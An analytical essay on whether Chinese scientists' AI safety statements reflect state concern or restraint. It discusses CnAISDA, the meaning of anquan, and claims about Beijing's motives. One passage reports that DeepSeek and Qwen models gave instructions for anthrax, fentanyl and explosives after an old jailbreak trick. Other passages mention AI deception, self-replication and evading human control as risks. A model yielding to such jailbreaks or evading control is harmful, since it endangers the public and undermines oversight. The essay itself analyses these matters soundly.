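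Sheehan also wrote that creating a Chinese body like the British and American AI safety institutes would be an "even stronger signal" than giving existing laboratories a role in regulation. CnAISDA launched about six months later, with several IDAIS signatories in leading positions. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called its emergence a "pivotal moment" for China's governance of advanced AI. They described it as a victory for experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but thought its influence within China still had to be shown.

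The best point in favour of this reading is that Sheehan set his test before he knew the result, and China passed at least part of it. But he had also said that the new body's mission, leadership and powers would show how seriously the government took AI risk, so the existence of CnAISDA meets only the easiest part of the test.

Official language has continued to change since then. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Party's main theoretical journal warned in November 2026 of AI that could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk from such an authoritative outlet, but the journal did not call for slowing AI development.

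### Tse's appeal to what the state has done

Tse cited government action to dispute a slogan he attributed to American policy and technology circles, "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" He pointed to a Politburo study session in April 2025, at which Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks, and a national emergency plan that lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. He added that regulators require safety assessments before companies release generative AI and had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. China had also issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined, and the number of Chinese technical papers on the safety of the most advanced AI had more than doubled in a year.

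These facts are harder to dismiss than signatures, because removing products and writing standards takes effort and imposes costs on companies. But they concern different dangers. Sheehan explained in 2024 that the safety assessments in China's early AI rules were meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. A regulator could withdraw thousands of products on those grounds without considering loss of control. The doubling of technical papers is more relevant, although it supports the claim about scientists better than the claim about leaders.

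Tse also quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can "step on the accelerator with confidence" unless the brakes work. Tse took this to mean that Chinese leaders regard safety as a precondition for speed. The remark is an effective reply to Americans who think safety rules would lose them the race, since it suggests that China does not see the rules as a handicap. But it is poor evidence of restraint, because Ding was presenting safety as a way to go faster.

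MIRI quotes the same speech, but chose the passage in which Ding warned against "reckless competition among countries" and offered to discuss rules under the United Nations. Tse's account suggests that Ding wanted to accelerate safely, while MIRI's suggests that he wanted countries to stop racing. The two are compatible if he wanted fast development under rules that China had helped to write.

### How MIRI chose its evidence

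The October version of MIRI's memo contains thirteen items. Eight record what the Chinese government said or agreed to, and Zeng Yi appears in four of the other five. The only scientist's signatures on joint statements that MIRI mentions are his, on the pause letter and the extinction statement. The memo is therefore mostly evidence of official concern, and its evidence on scientists depends heavily on Zeng, who has been among the most outspoken scientists in China.

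The omissions in MIRI's memo matter more. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) recounts that on 14 September 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun sharply rebuked an essay on AI safety by Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, who had called for a slower pace. MIRI updated its memo a month later and left out the rebuke. Lack of time can't explain the omission, because the same update added a passage on self-improving AI from a Chinese standards document also published in September.

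MIRI's opening sentence has a similar weakness. MIRI cites China's 2017 national AI development plan to show that the country has signalled a willingness to engage on AI governance "since at least 2017". The plan does discuss governance, but its central goal was to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

These omissions damage the memo more for some uses than for others. A few genuine counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that Chinese officials see no danger, even though MIRI went looking for them, and the memo's title makes clear that it collects favourable evidence. But a reader who wants to know how China would respond to a proposal to slow down also needs the unfavourable evidence, and the ministry's response to an actual proposal is among the most relevant.

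The writers who make this case also draw on one another. MIRI took its interview with Zeng Yi from Concordia AI and its account of CnAISDA's leadership from the Carnegie Endowment. The Carnegie Council's podcast was an interview with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng. Someone who finds the argument in five places may therefore be reading the work of two organisations. This doesn't make the argument wrong, since few Westerners read Chinese policy documents and somebody has to translate them. However, Tse said in a later interview that Concordia AI advises Chinese government bodies and helps write national standards. This work gives him knowledge that outsiders lack, but also a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

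### Shifting the burden of proof

The later interview was for The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Chinese AI*. Its host, Nathan Labenz, had just been at a conference in Berkeley, where he was struck by how many people, including technical staff at leading AI companies, took for granted that China would never slow down or did not care about safety. He argued that anyone who uses a claim about China to justify taking risks should have to support it. He did not say that Tse had proved the people in Berkeley wrong, and he pointed out that he had never been to China himself.

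People who argue that America cannot slow down because China will not are asking Americans to accept a danger that could be catastrophic because of a prediction about another country. The statements and the official texts are better used to show that this prediction needs an argument than to refute it. They can show this without proving that China would slow down.

Labenz's positive evidence was less convincing. He pointed out that China had declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration allowed their sale, and asked whether a country putting the AI race above everything else would turn down chips. Such a country might do so to build up its own chipmakers, or because it suspected American hardware of being insecure.

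Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, made more direct use of a joint statement in September 2024. Some AI entrepreneurs and researchers had warned that a California safety bill would let "places like China" take the lead. She replied in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2024) that "using China as an excuse to avoid meaningful oversight is not a valid argument", and cited the Venice meeting, where Yao had joined Bengio and Hinton in calling for global cooperation. She claimed only that the scientists had shown "it is possible to find some common ground", and doubted that the American and Chinese governments would work together soon. She based most of her case on the rules China already had, which had not stopped its AI industry from advancing rapidly.

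Tse himself used the Beijing red lines for another purpose at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the transcript that Concordia AI published, he told the ministers' session that governments should agree on red lines, test for early signs that a system was nearing one, and prepare responses in advance. He offered the Beijing list as a model for the first task, and Bengio was the only signatory he named. China was one participant among many at the session, so he had no need to dwell on the Chinese names that make the list surprising to Americans.

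Nathan Gardels, whose Berggruen Institute hosted the Venice meeting, emphasised that scientists from both sides had agreed. But in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, he drew the main dividing line between worried scientists and the people developing AI for profit or national security. He thought momentum had passed to "the most ambitious and least cautious" in both East and West. If he is right, the scientists' agreement shows that concern about AI crosses borders, but also that little of it reaches the people in charge.

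### From concern to cooperation

Sheehan conceded in 2024 that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about safety, which weakens a simple rebuttal of the claim. Chinese policy advisers often repeated the Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Sheehan expected safety work to grow alongside the effort to catch up, but called binding international agreements on advanced AI "a long shot".

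Sheehan thought something much narrower was possible. During the Cold War the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, because it was safer if its enemy had it too. He suggested that the same reasoning might one day apply to AI, though he knew of no equivalent technology. The United States and China would first have to recognise a common threat, and he thought they were closer to doing so than a year earlier.

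The fourth step of the argument is therefore sound for exchanges of test methods but unsupported for a joint slowdown. Two governments that both fear an AI accident can gain from exchanging test methods even while they compete, so concern is nearly enough. A joint slowdown takes more than concern, because each government must give up something valuable and check that the other has done the same. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, cites Chinese scientists' participation in safety discussions as a reason to put AI safety on the agenda of high-level meetings, a conclusion modest enough for the evidence to support.

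By 2026 Sheehan had stopped basing his policy proposals on Chinese concern. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own systems out of self-interest, whatever the other does. The two would share some threat information and testing methods, and would treat any binding agreement as a bonus. He wanted America to walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government that acts on safety as a grudging concession won't do it well.

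He also described detailed conversation as a more demanding test of sincerity than a signature. He argued that Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but that such a conversation often makes clear whether they have thought hard about the risk and put effort into safeguards. Thorbecke had moved in the same direction by September 2026. In a column reprinted by Jewish World Review, she wrote that talks should aim to show each side what the other fears and is doing about it, without requiring trust.

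Sheehan examined restraint directly in response to Amodei's proposal. He first judged, in Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, that neither country was ready to slow down. Two months later, in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) looked beyond the Foreign Ministry's response to the wider Chinese debate. They found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown would work, but not outright rejection. Official attacks had mostly concerned how he talked about China, since his essay also called for tighter chip controls against it. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried and interested in a slower pace as one possible response, but the two reported that the wider community was "in no way embracing pacing". Those conversations are closer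 to evidence of restraint than anything in the joint statements, although they show only that some people were considering a slowdown and not that the government had adopted one.

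## The reading that the scientists are sincere but do not decide

Several Western researchers who follow Chinese AI policy accept that the scientists who signed the joint statements mean what they sign, but doubt that they can make the state act on it. Singer and colleagues, whose history of CnAISDA draws on dozens of interviews, judged that the experts behind it "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks" but hold a minority position in a policy debate that is mostly about development and competitiveness.

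If this reading is right, how much the scientists' concern matters depends on how experts' views reach Chinese policymakers. A similar question arose with Soviet scientists' warnings about nuclear weapons.

### Routes into policy

Chinese academics have more say in policy than their American counterparts, largely because they sit on the government's advisory bodies. But Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so research priorities tend to follow national ones. Professors probably get a hearing most easily on subjects the Party already cares about.

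One of these routes, through the Ministry of Science and Technology, has narrowed. An expert committee at the ministry produced the 2021 norm on keeping AI under human control. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, reports that the ministry has had less to do with domestic AI rules since a reorganisation in 2023 and now mainly advises the top leadership on science strategy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules, and Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs the Party commission above it. The CAC focused mostly on political content in its first years of AI regulation, and has paid more attention to other risks only in the past two years or so.

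State-backed laboratories offer scientists a newer route into policymaking. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, has set up a working group on AI *anquan*. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the group, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. The vice-chairs include Wei Kai, who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, and a member of a research institute under the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Sheehan expects the group to become central to how the Party-state understands and handles the risks of the most advanced AI. A post in the group gives a scientist more practical influence than signing a statement does, because Chinese regulators rely on technical standards to specify how companies must test their models.

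Scholars also speak for the state abroad. Liang Zheng is vice dean of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, which Xue Lan heads. The institute reports that Liang served as the Chinese expert in a working group at India's AI summit in February 2026 and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents (I-AIIG, 2026). A vice minister gave China's speech at the summit.

The clearest case of experts changing a Chinese AI rule dates from 2023. That April, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that scholars then held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly for similar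 ones. The final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

This episode shows that Chinese officials will revise a rule when experts object, but the experts were asking for a looser rule. The companies supported them, and a weak economy had already made the leadership want faster development. Nobody has documented a case in which scientists persuaded Beijing to impose a costly limit on companies because of catastrophic risk. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, summarises an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, discussed the 2023 changes. According to the summary, China still doesn't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for its most advanced AI, and relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government.

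The academics' advantage over company executives may also be shrinking. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Singer and Sheehan expected such attention to give AI company heads a direct way to influence the most important policymakers.

### How the scientists got CnAISDA

CnAISDA is the best test of what the concerned scientists can achieve, because they wanted a national AI safety institute and got something like one. Singer and colleagues name Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi as its main builders.

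Foreign statements and summits helped them in two ways. According to Singer and colleagues, AI safety became a legitimate subject for Chinese policy because senior Chinese figures signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and attended the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The summit also gave them a model to copy, since Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes there.

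The campaign became visible in June 2024, when several Chinese speakers at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai soon competed for the role, and some set up websites claiming it. That September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", months before any official announcement.

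Meanwhile, the United States was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, in San Francisco that November. Sheehan's guide says that foreign contacts told China it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation, and that Chinese experts who cared about safety then began pressing the government to create one. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, does not settle why China was not among the network's ten founding members. It raises the possibilities that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners or that Chinese bureaucracy was slow. Individual Chinese experts did attend some of the San Francisco sessions.

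If Sheehan's account is right, the scientists could persuade officials who did not share their fears by arguing that China needed an institute to avoid being excluded. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, too late to take part in the San Francisco meeting three months earlier.

### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

CnAISDA is a network of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This arrangement spared the government from choosing between rivals. The most surprising member is an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, because the centre has little track record in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent the development side against the safety experts.

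CnAISDA can speak for China in talks with foreign safety institutes and can advise the government, but it cannot make a company submit a model for testing. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. Some of the Chinese network's members test models, but they did so before the network existed.

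In a document they circulated in Paris, the network's founders asked for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. These requests closely resemble the IDAIS statements. In the Chinese version, the founders asked for early warning about such systems but did not mention thresholds. The network's English name also puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first.

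Singer and colleagues concluded that the government's backing of CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They base this mostly on the network's design. A government worried about its own companies' models would want a body that could inspect them, whereas CnAISDA launched at a foreign summit with an English-only website. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because a worried government might also have ended up with a weak network if its ministries could not agree on who should run a strong one. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy did compete for control.

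In October 2025, the same three researchers returned to the subject in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Their earlier paper had named that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. CnAISDA held well-attended panels there on topics such as technical verification, and Chinese companies renewed voluntary safety commitments under its name, although DeepSeek did not join this time. The researchers called CnAISDA "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" and said it had taken little substantive action against risks on a global scale. They thought a larger domestic role for it would be stronger evidence that the leadership was concerned.

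CnAISDA had not visibly acquired that role a year later. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes an event the network held at the next Shanghai conference, on 18 July 2026, for more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies. Yao listed misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as three kinds of risk, and presented his Tsinghua team's work on automating safety tests for advanced models. The network says it plans to continue research on testing, promote standards and talk to foreign institutes. In June, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) had found that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

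The scientists therefore won a platform for dealing with foreigners, and the state conceded very little by granting it. They might still use the standing it gives them to influence domestic rules, as Zhou and Wei now can. But neither has needed CnAISDA for this, since both already worked for institutions that Chinese regulators consult.

### "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"

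Policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that uses the word *anquan* in Chinese, so that slow development counts as a safety problem in its own right. This explains much of the difficulty the scientists face. A scientist who wants to delay a dangerous system has to convince officials that releasing it would be worse for China than falling behind.

Zhang Linghan used the saying as the title of her analysis of the 2023 generative AI rules. It appealed because ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, economic growth had fallen to about 3% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The government put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law and gave the job of coordinating AI policy to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), its economic planning agency. Sheehan was told that CnAISDA, the scientists' network, also comes under the NDRC, which would put it beneath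 the agency that leads China's drive to spread AI through the economy.

Singer and Sheehan place these events in a longer cycle, in which the Party loosens control over technology when it sees China as behind and tightens control when it sees China as strong. During the last tightening, from 2020 to 2022, the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. Beijing can restrain its companies at great expense when it thinks its own authority or social goals are at stake. The scientists have not yet convinced the leadership that advanced AI poses a comparable threat. Singer and Sheehan write that China's progress on the most serious AI risks between late 2022 and early 2025 was "slow and largely limited to its scientific expert community".

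An accident could change this quickly. Singer and colleagues expected that a major AI incident would shift officials' attention from promoting innovation to managing risk, and that an incident involving a Chinese model would cause the leadership more trouble than one involving a foreign model that most citizens cannot use. Officials would then quickly need tests, thresholds and emergency plans, which the scientists have been drafting for years.

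### AI safety in parallel

If Chinese scientists do not decide policy, an agreement with them does not bind China. But they can still learn a better testing method and take it back to the laboratories and committees that write Chinese standards. Sheehan's July 2026 proposal, "AI safety in parallel", would work in roughly this way. Each country would act on its own risks, and talks would help it do so better.

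He gives the talks two purposes. One is to make each country's systems safer by sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Because a method of testing for an ability can also help someone build it, he suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability, and says a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. In return, the Chinese could share what they have learned from years of registering and testing models without greatly slowing innovation.

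The other purpose of talks is to reduce fear. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has none and race harder. Sheehan expects talks to create confidence that the other side understands the technology, its risks and how to reduce them, but not to create trust.

He also wants to keep safety out of any bargain over chips. The hostile official reaction to Dario Amodei's essay, which had combined the two subjects, supports him. Sheehan and Zhuang thought the reaction was predictable, because the Party will always respond to an attack on itself rather than to the proposal that comes with it. But keeping the two separate would mean giving up one of the few things America could offer a Chinese leadership that does not already want safety for its own sake.

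The proposal also faces a difficulty that Sheehan himself describes in his guide to the bureaucracy. The Chinese best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and those with power often have little experience of such talks or little desire to hold them. A good conversation with Yao or Xue would show that they understand the risk, which their signatures already suggest, but would reveal much less about the Politburo. To address this, Sheehan suggests a delegation led by the NDRC, with the CAC handling discussions of testing. The Asia Society analysts see a similar gap between expertise and authority in Washington, where the government's main centre for testing AI models cannot block a release and the White House forced out the centre's new head after four days in April 2026.

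A more basic objection is that parallel action may not be enough. Self-interest will lead each government to adopt safeguards that are easy to adopt or that protect its own citizens from its own systems. It gives neither a reason to accept a delay that would let the other pull ahead, and the four-step argument about China is about that kind of delay. Better mutual understanding could make matters worse if each side learned that the other knew the danger and was going ahead anyway. Sheehan defends his approach as a place to start, but grants that it "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops. He says both countries would then have to adapt quickly.

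## The reading that the statements serve Beijing or mean something else

Sheehan and Singer question how much power the Chinese scientists have but believe they mean what they say. Harsher sceptics question whether the signatures show anything about China. They make three independent arguments. Some argue that signing requires no sacrifice, others that "AI safety" means something different in China, and others that Beijing gains when Americans worry about AI.

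### Signing costs little

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and could make it whether or not it was sincere. The joint statements fit this definition for the Chinese state. No government signed them, and nobody will penalise China if a Chinese company builds a system that crosses a red line. A leadership that intended to race would lose nothing by letting a dozen professors sign, and might gain some goodwill abroad.

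This argument predates the IDAIS statements. In April 2023, some Western readers took a new Chinese guideline on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit the technology. Lao Mein (2023), a pseudonymous author writing from China, responded in the LessWrong post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* that the guideline was "a PR statement." Lao Mein pointed out that it dealt with data and training, and that a country can regulate nuclear power without wanting to give up nuclear weapons. Lao Mein also wrote that Chinese scientists know which phrases help to get a paper published in the West, so a sentence expressing concern about AI in one of their papers does not show that China's intellectuals take the danger seriously.

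One reader complained that the post offered almost no evidence. Lao Mein saw no field of AI safety research in China and predicted there would still be none in five years if nothing changed, but Tse's figures for technical papers show that the field was growing quickly by 2025.

The post also gives a good reason to doubt that signing is risk-free. "Weird ideas are penalized a lot more harshly here," Lao Mein wrote, and mocked the idea of a scientist taking fears about AI to a friend in the Politburo. If that is right, a Chinese professor takes a greater risk than an American one by publicly warning of human extinction, so the signature is stronger evidence of sincere concern. A sceptic can reply that official approval removes the risk, but that approval would itself be slight evidence that officials consider the subject respectable.

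In the comments, Lao Mein described colleagues who did not deny the risk when they heard about it. They found it interesting, said they might work on it if a company paid well, and went back to their tasks. Their concern was sincere but did not affect what they did.

A statement that doesn't bind the speaker can still be informative if the speaker gains by telling the truth. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, so each can believe the other's signal about which side to take. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who plans to race gains if the other holds back, so players will promise caution whether or not they mean it. Stopping terrorists from misusing AI, the subject of the London statement, is closer to the drivers' case, while limiting self-improving AI, the subject of the Beijing statement's replication line, is closer to the dilemma. Americans therefore have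 more reason to trust what the Chinese say about terrorism than what they say about self-improving AI, although the replication line matters more to the argument about a slowdown.

Comparing what people promise with what they do is a better test of whether they mean it. Late in 2025, the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, reported that it had easily obtained accurate instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and explosives from DeepSeek's R1 model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max also gave detailed recipes. Both models responded to a three-year-old trick that OpenAI had long since blocked. Both Chinese companies had signed a domestic safety pledge in December 2024. The result counts heavily against that pledge, but much less against the IDAIS statements, since nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba is listed as a signatory to the first four.

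The cheap-talk argument therefore removes almost all the support that the signatures might give to claims of restraint, and much of what they give to claims of official concern. It weakens the claim that the scientists themselves are concerned far less. A professor may give something up by signing even if the state does not, and a Turing Award winner has little reason to sign just to attend another foreign conference.

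### What *anquan* covers

*Anquan* can mean either safety or security, so translators have to choose, and their choice can make Chinese and Western views look closer than they are. The December 2024 pledge had *anquan* in its Chinese title and "AI safety and security" in its English version. Singer read the pledge as a "surprising consensus" between leading developers in both countries.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project challenged that reading in July 2025 by looking at what Chinese regulators make companies test. The CAC, China's internet regulator, had released a standard that March listing 31 main *anquan* risks. Violations of "core socialist values" come first, including "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped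 draft the standard, treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and public artwork as possible terrorism.

Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to this standard. Colville inferred that they probably understood "AI safety" in the pledge as the standard does, as a Party-led project that puts political security first. He also put questions to some of their chatbots. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's chatbot denied that any such process existed. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing red lines sixteen months earlier.

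The security services use the word in much the same way. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. Channing Lee describes it in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American group that works on technology competition. Chen began with political security, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter control of online information, but not slower development. Lee argues that the main Chinese debate is between control and speed, rather than between safety and speed as in America. She also questions whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI.

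Daniel Remler, a senior fellow at CNAS who used to lead AI policy in the State Department's technology envoy's office, argued in *Red Lines* (2026) that Beijing leaves terms such as "AI safety" undefined abroad, and that this hides an authoritarian conception of them at home. He cited rules from 2022 and 2023 that require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values", and a 2025 official safety framework that lists "challenges to existing social order" among its risks. He concluded that China's system of AI rules "is not about safety in the Western sense" and exists to keep the Party in control. He called Western advocates of cooperation on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety.

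Remler's warning matters most to negotiators. If China and another government promised each other "AI safety" without defining it, China could claim to have kept the promise by tightening censorship. His evidence also adds to the doubts about Tse's figures for product removals and new standards.

But the Beijing red lines name specific dangers, such as self-replication and deception. Whether a model crosses any of the five lines does not depend on whether it recites Party doctrine or discusses Taiwan freely. Translating *anquan* differently would not turn a ban on unapproved self-copying into a rule about socialist values. Remler's evidence on this point consists of laws, regulations and official plans, which show how the Chinese state uses the word but not what Andrew Yao means when he signs a text that hardly depends on it.

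Official usage isn't uniform either. Colville acknowledged that some of the 31 risks match international standards. According to Lee, the CAC's latest safety framework recognises loss of control and the biological risks of AI, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has its own framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. The Party journal that warned in November 2026 of a threat to human survival said AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect of it, a reason unrelated to censorship. But jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers find the journal's term for an "intelligence explosion" looser, closer to "intelligence burst".

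Remler's own account of the Party also suggests why it might fear losing control of AI. He describes a system that "does not tolerate independent power centers". An AI that pursued its own goals and resisted correction would be such a centre, so a leadership preoccupied with political control has at least as much reason to fear one as a liberal government does. Remler mostly leaves uncontrolled AI to other researchers because the problem may not be unique to Chinese systems. That is a sensible limit for a study of threats from China, but it means he says little about the danger on which the signatories spend most of their effort.

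Lee's question about whose control Xi means points to a gap in the red lines, which require people to control AI but do not specify which people. A system that obeyed only the Politburo could satisfy all five. None of the lines covers a government that uses AI to watch or censor its own citizens. Colville counts an authoritarian government's power to shape public opinion through AI among the catastrophic risks, but Chinese signatories could hardly have endorsed a red line against it.

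Colville wrote in July 2025 that the Party's long-term aims for AI place "serious constraints" on Chinese companies and scientists. In his later article for the China Media Project, he allowed that some of the scientists "may seem genuinely motivated" by safety, but warned against assuming that they can "push against the grain". He did not accuse them of lying. A scientist under such constraints can sincerely sign a warning about deceptive machines and still be unable to sign one about censorship, so the joint statements can reflect real fears without including everything the signatories fear.

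The dispute over *anquan* therefore matters mainly for judging official concern, where it is a strong reason to discount any text that does not name a specific danger. It barely weakens the evidence that scientists are concerned. It also has little direct bearing on restraint, because a government could understand "safety" exactly as Bengio does and still refuse to slow down.

### What Beijing would gain from American caution

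The cheap-talk argument assumes that Beijing loses nothing from the signatures. Other sceptics go further and claim that Beijing benefits from them. This would make the signatures even weaker evidence of official concern, because leaders who cared nothing about the danger would still have a reason to encourage signing. If unconcerned leaders wanted the signatures as much as worried leaders did, the probability of official concern in the earlier worked example would stay at 30% instead of rising to about 41%.

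The most obvious benefit to Beijing would be slowing the United States, which is ahead. If American companies paused while Chinese companies carried on, China would catch up. But a pause that held both countries at their current levels would preserve America's lead, as Chinese commentators suspect. Qi reported that Chinese experts think Americans who want to slow down and Americans who reject a moratorium share the aim of containing China. People in each country therefore suspect that a slowdown would favour the other, and who is right depends on the terms. The IDAIS statements call for limits on both sides and audits to check them, so they would be a poor way to hold back America alone.

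Beijing had an excellent opportunity to play such a trick over one weekend in September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined Dario Amodei in calling for slower development. It could have praised them to encourage American self-restraint, without giving anything up. Instead Beijing issued the rebuke that MIRI left out of its memo and complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports. Beijing still acknowledged some dangers from AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin's essay on the six risks came out that same weekend.

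The episode is an imperfect test, because Amodei did more than ask for chip controls. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). A Chinese spokesman was unlikely to welcome that, whatever he thought of a slowdown. But a clever enough strategist would have ignored the insult and applauded the pause. The reply fits a government that wants to avoid limits on itself better than one that plans to talk America into stopping.

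Beijing might also use safety talk to move decisions to the United Nations. Remler describes a long campaign to make the UN the main venue for AI governance, because China can build coalitions of developing countries there and keep nongovernmental organisations out. China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. In late 2025 *Nature* published an article urging other governments to join it, which the China Media Project cited as a sign of how attractive China's promises on AI had become to Western scientists. Colville found an unusually frank statement of motive in an expert commentary published with the CAC's new safety framework. According to the commentary, the framework would help to "gain international trust" and lay the foundation for Chinese AI "to expand globally".

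That commentary is good evidence that some Chinese officials value a reputation for safety as a way to increase exports. It does not show that the reputation is undeserved, since a carmaker also sells more cars by making safe ones. A diplomat who wanted to quote the IDAIS statements in support of Beijing's programme would have to quote selectively. Remler says that China's proposals make state sovereignty the organising principle of AI governance, but the outside audits that the scientists requested in Beijing and Venice would limit China's sovereignty as much as America's.

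The London statement is even harder to explain as serving Beijing. Colville said China could not reverse its policy of publishing models openly, because openness has been part of national strategy since 2021 and Xi promised in November 2025 to deepen cooperation on it. Five months later, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the statement, which singles out open-weight models as those where delays before release matter most.

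### The allegation about American data centres

In 2026 the suspicion that Beijing benefits from American worry about AI became a specific allegation that China is behind local opposition to data centres in the United States. The original report is *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published on 18 May by the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI), which campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, had been chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Bessent.

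Lyman named two IDAIS signatories, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who had spoken at a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in the Capitol in April. He called the panel the "culmination" of an influence campaign, and offered three kinds of evidence for the campaign:

- Chinese state media had published openly attributed stories that blamed data centres for rising American electricity bills, while the Chinese state paid up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres.
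- Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, had given about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. Some groups in his network oppose data centres or chip controls, and their positions often match Beijing's. No group in the network had faced charges under the law on foreign agents.
- Foundations tied to Swiss and British billionaires had funded American advocacy groups, some of which signed a letter from more than 230 organisations demanding a national moratorium on new data centres.

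The last of these is evidence of foreign money but hardly of Chinese influence. According to Lyman's own figures, 12 groups that fight data centres received more than $39 million from foreign donors, mainly Swiss, British and Danish. He left open whether the three streams "formally coordinate".

Lyman's case against Zeng and Xue rests on their appearances in Chinese state media. Zeng wrote there about AI ethics and against "exclusive groups" of countries, and Xue said that American chip controls were counterproductive. Lyman quotes neither man on data centres. He also mistakenly placed Xue's February 2025 interview "less than three months" before the panel, when the gap was 14 months, which makes the apparent link stronger.

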